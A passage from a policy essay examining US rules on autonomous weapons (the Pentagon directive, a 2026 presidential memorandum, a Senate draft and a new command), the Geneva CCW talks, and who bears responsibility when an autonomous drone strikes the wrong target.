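| Supervises a crewed ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Steers a fibre-optic attack drone by hand until impact | Outside the directive, like other manually guided munitions | No |

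Some cases are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one.

A weapon's category can also change without new hardware. The same essay describes the Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril, which can carry out an entire mission by itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still decided whether it should attack. Removing the operator's decision would make it an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without specific approval, unless the new use is exempt from senior review.

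Above all, the directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the directive does not require manual control or a human in the loop. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

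A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or obtain more input from an operator. Without a link to the operator, it can only end the attack. If the drone can no longer establish whether it is inside the rectangle, it should not attack.

Weapons that need senior review must pass it before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must approve each time: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research in the first review or for acquisition in the second. They check the limits on time and area, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans or results, and the legal review. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial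 change to the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures can require a new review.

The main exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against objects such as missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements, however the department buys them. Tests must include adversaries who adapt and check for unanticipated behaviour. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure, so officials must decide what failure rate to accept.

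The directive sets a procedure for approving autonomous weapons and does not ban them. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, but the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out.

It also appears to exempt programs that recommend targets to headquarters staff, such as Maven, because it covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the Pentagon adopted that view, a system such as Maven might need the same kind of testing and review as a drone, depending on how much it decides.

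The directive relies partly on the Pentagon's wider guidance on responsible AI, which programmes follow unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their requirements were not aligned with the guidance, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidance had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because a force would rely on it to learn that a weapon was failing in new surroundings.

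### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. On 13 August the Pentagon's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. No updated version appears to have become public by early December, so any changes remain unknown. A reviewer of an American weapon should ask the Pentagon which version applies.

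The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) could support either stricter or looser rules. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. By that definition, the drone in the example stopped being controllable at 14:10. The memorandum's accountability section makes commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention civilians harmed in an attack.

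The short deadline worried some legislators. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths in allied countries. American forces could lose access to bases or airspace after such an incident, so an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause one. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

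### Targeting doctrine, Congress and a new command

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It also describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

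A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the passage in the doctrine, because that passage is about the future. But it describes a stricter standard than the directive, which allows senior officials to approve weapons with no person in the loop. A press statement does not bind the department, so legislators who want the stricter standard would have to write it into law.

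The US Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a weaker standard in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the directive's review process and "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Weapons would have to allow supervision and intervention, include a fail-safe way to return to manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI or autonomy to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban using them to help choose nuclear targets.

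These provisions might not rule out the drone in the example. It could have an abort function that works only until jamming begins, and the courts or the Pentagon would have to decide whether that meets the requirements. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and would give more work to the testing office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

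In the latest available accounts, the provisions were still proposals. The full Senate and the House of Representatives would have to approve them before the president could sign them into law.

The same draft includes a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced the Pentagon's own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which The Straits Times reports would join 11 existing combatant commands. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law but may need Congress to give it special powers over budgets and purchasing. The Senate's version would have its own authority to run operational tests. That could speed up testing, but the command responsible for spreading the weapons would also help judge whether they were ready.

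The command is not yet operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The Pentagon planned to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, dated 30 November 2026, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

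The Pentagon has also tried to prevent suppliers from imposing limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says that Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

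"Any lawful use" can include fully autonomous weapons, since the directive provides a way to approve them. NSPM-11 also requires the government to ensure that no company can, without official approval, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. Troops need tools that a supplier cannot switch off during an operation, but a supplier's restrictions can also be a check from outside the chain of command. Removing those restrictions leaves more of the responsibility with Congress and the Pentagon's own reviewers.

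### The Geneva talks

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

A group of government experts worked on a draft text until September 2026. Its drafts from 2024 and 2025 already proposed banning weapons that cannot be used in accordance with humanitarian law and regulating others by limiting their targets, duration and area of operation. They also called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, combining the terms favoured by rival groups of states. Such rules would not automatically make the drone illegal, but a commander would have to show that the rectangle, the hour and the object type were narrow enough.

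The CCW's Review Conference in November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. According to Anews, they will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. However, the UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty completed by the end of 2026. The existing rules continue to apply until states agree on new ones.

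The United States, Russia and Israel have all argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the United States said it had deliberately not specified the appropriate level of human judgment because that level varies with circumstances. Russia has told the expert group that each state should decide how to exercise human control, and that direct control by an operator is only one option. Israel has said that people will exercise judgment throughout a weapon's life cycle, including design and testing. All three positions could allow the attack at 14:35 if it complied with the general rules of humanitarian law.

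China has proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the group, it listed five features: the weapon is lethal, has no human control during the entire process, cannot be stopped once started, has indiscriminate effects, and can learn to go beyond what people expected. If the ban covers only weapons with all five, it would affect little that militaries plan to build, because few would want such a weapon. The drone in the example does not learn during flight and had human supervision until 14:10, so it would probably fall outside the definition.

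Ukraine's public statements are more about its own practice than about a treaty. Officials emphasise that operators choose the targets of interceptor drones, but they have also described tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets. Ukraine is defending itself under heavy jamming, so it has an obvious interest in keeping both options.

Supporters of a treaty want binding limits. In September 2025, Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The month before the Review Conference, 163 states, about 84 percent of UN members, supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. These states do not necessarily agree on what the instrument should contain, and their majority cannot override an objection in the CCW. They could negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of the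 bans on landmines and cluster munitions did, but the main military powers might then stay out.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict all others. For the weapons it would restrict, its 2021 recommendations include using them only where there are no civilians and keeping a person able to intervene in time. The drone could meet the first condition if the farmland were empty, but from 14:10 it would fail the second.

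### Human judgment and human control

"Meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" lead to different answers for the drone. Campaigners introduced the term "meaningful human control" in the early 2010s, and states have not agreed on a single definition. Stricter definitions require that someone can intervene until the end, which would forbid the attack at 14:35. Looser definitions accept limits set in advance if the user understands the weapon and can predict what it will do. A careful decision at 14:00 could be enough under "appropriate human judgment", even if nobody had any influence afterwards.

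The argument for requiring human judgment rather than constant control is that constant control is unnecessary and sometimes impossible, as in missile defence. Many guided missiles continue to their targets without contact with an operator. A rule that required the ability to intervene until impact could ban these missiles as well as autonomous drones. It could also encourage forces to use unguided shells, which crews cannot control after firing either.

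But a standard without a fixed minimum is hard to enforce. A commander could approve a 3-by-4-kilometre rectangle for an hour, or a whole province for a week, and describe both as exercising judgment. "Control" has a similar weakness if it only requires that a person have access to a stop button. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had to decide whether to fire, but lacked the evidence to decide well.

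Measurable conditions, such as a maximum area and a maximum time since someone last saw the target, would make either term more useful. The directive already requires limits on time and area, but commanders and reviewers decide how large those limits are. A legislator could keep the word "judgment" and still set maximum values in the rules for particular weapons.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike

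Suppose the vehicle at 14:35 was a farmer's lorry and the strike killed him. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that perhaps nobody deserves the blame for deaths like this. The operator and the commander did not choose the lorry, the developer had warned that the software sometimes makes mistakes, and punishing the drone would be meaningless. Human Rights Watch (2023) also calls the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability.

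Criminal responsibility for a drone's mistakes is hard to establish. Prosecutors in a war-crimes case generally have to prove that a person intended the act or knew what it would cause, and courts differ on whether recklessness is enough. Under command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this doctrine does not easily cover a drone's mistakes because a drone cannot commit a crime.

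The reply is that people remain responsible for their own decisions, and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. A state can compensate victims without anyone going to prison. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay about $62 million to the families of the Iranian victims of Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. Who should be held responsible for the farmer's death depends on what went wrong.

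| What happened | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|
| The commander knew that farm lorries filled the area and that the software could not tell them apart | The commander, possibly for a war crime |
| The commander used the drone outside its approved conditions | The commander, at least for disobeying orders |
| The operator saw farm lorries on the video before 14:10 and did not report them | The operator, if reporting them was part of the job |
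| The developer hid failed tests | The company and the people who hid them |
| Everyone followed sound procedures and a rare error occurred | The state, but probably no individual |

The gap is therefore real but narrower than argued, because it is widest in the bottom row. Ordinary weapons leave the same gap when a shell falls short and nobody is at fault, but autonomous weapons could make it more common. At an error rate of 1 percent, 1,000 attacks would include about ten wrongful strikes. Somebody decided to accept that foreseeable total, even though each strike may look like an unforeseeable accident.

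An approval record would name the person who accepted the error rate, the area, the time limit and the lost-link behaviour. An investigator could then establish whether the drone's commander knew how often its software mistook farm lorries for military trucks. The Senate draft would require weapons to record how they selected targets, but the drone's log would show only why it attacked the lorry and would not identify who had accepted the risk of such a mistake.
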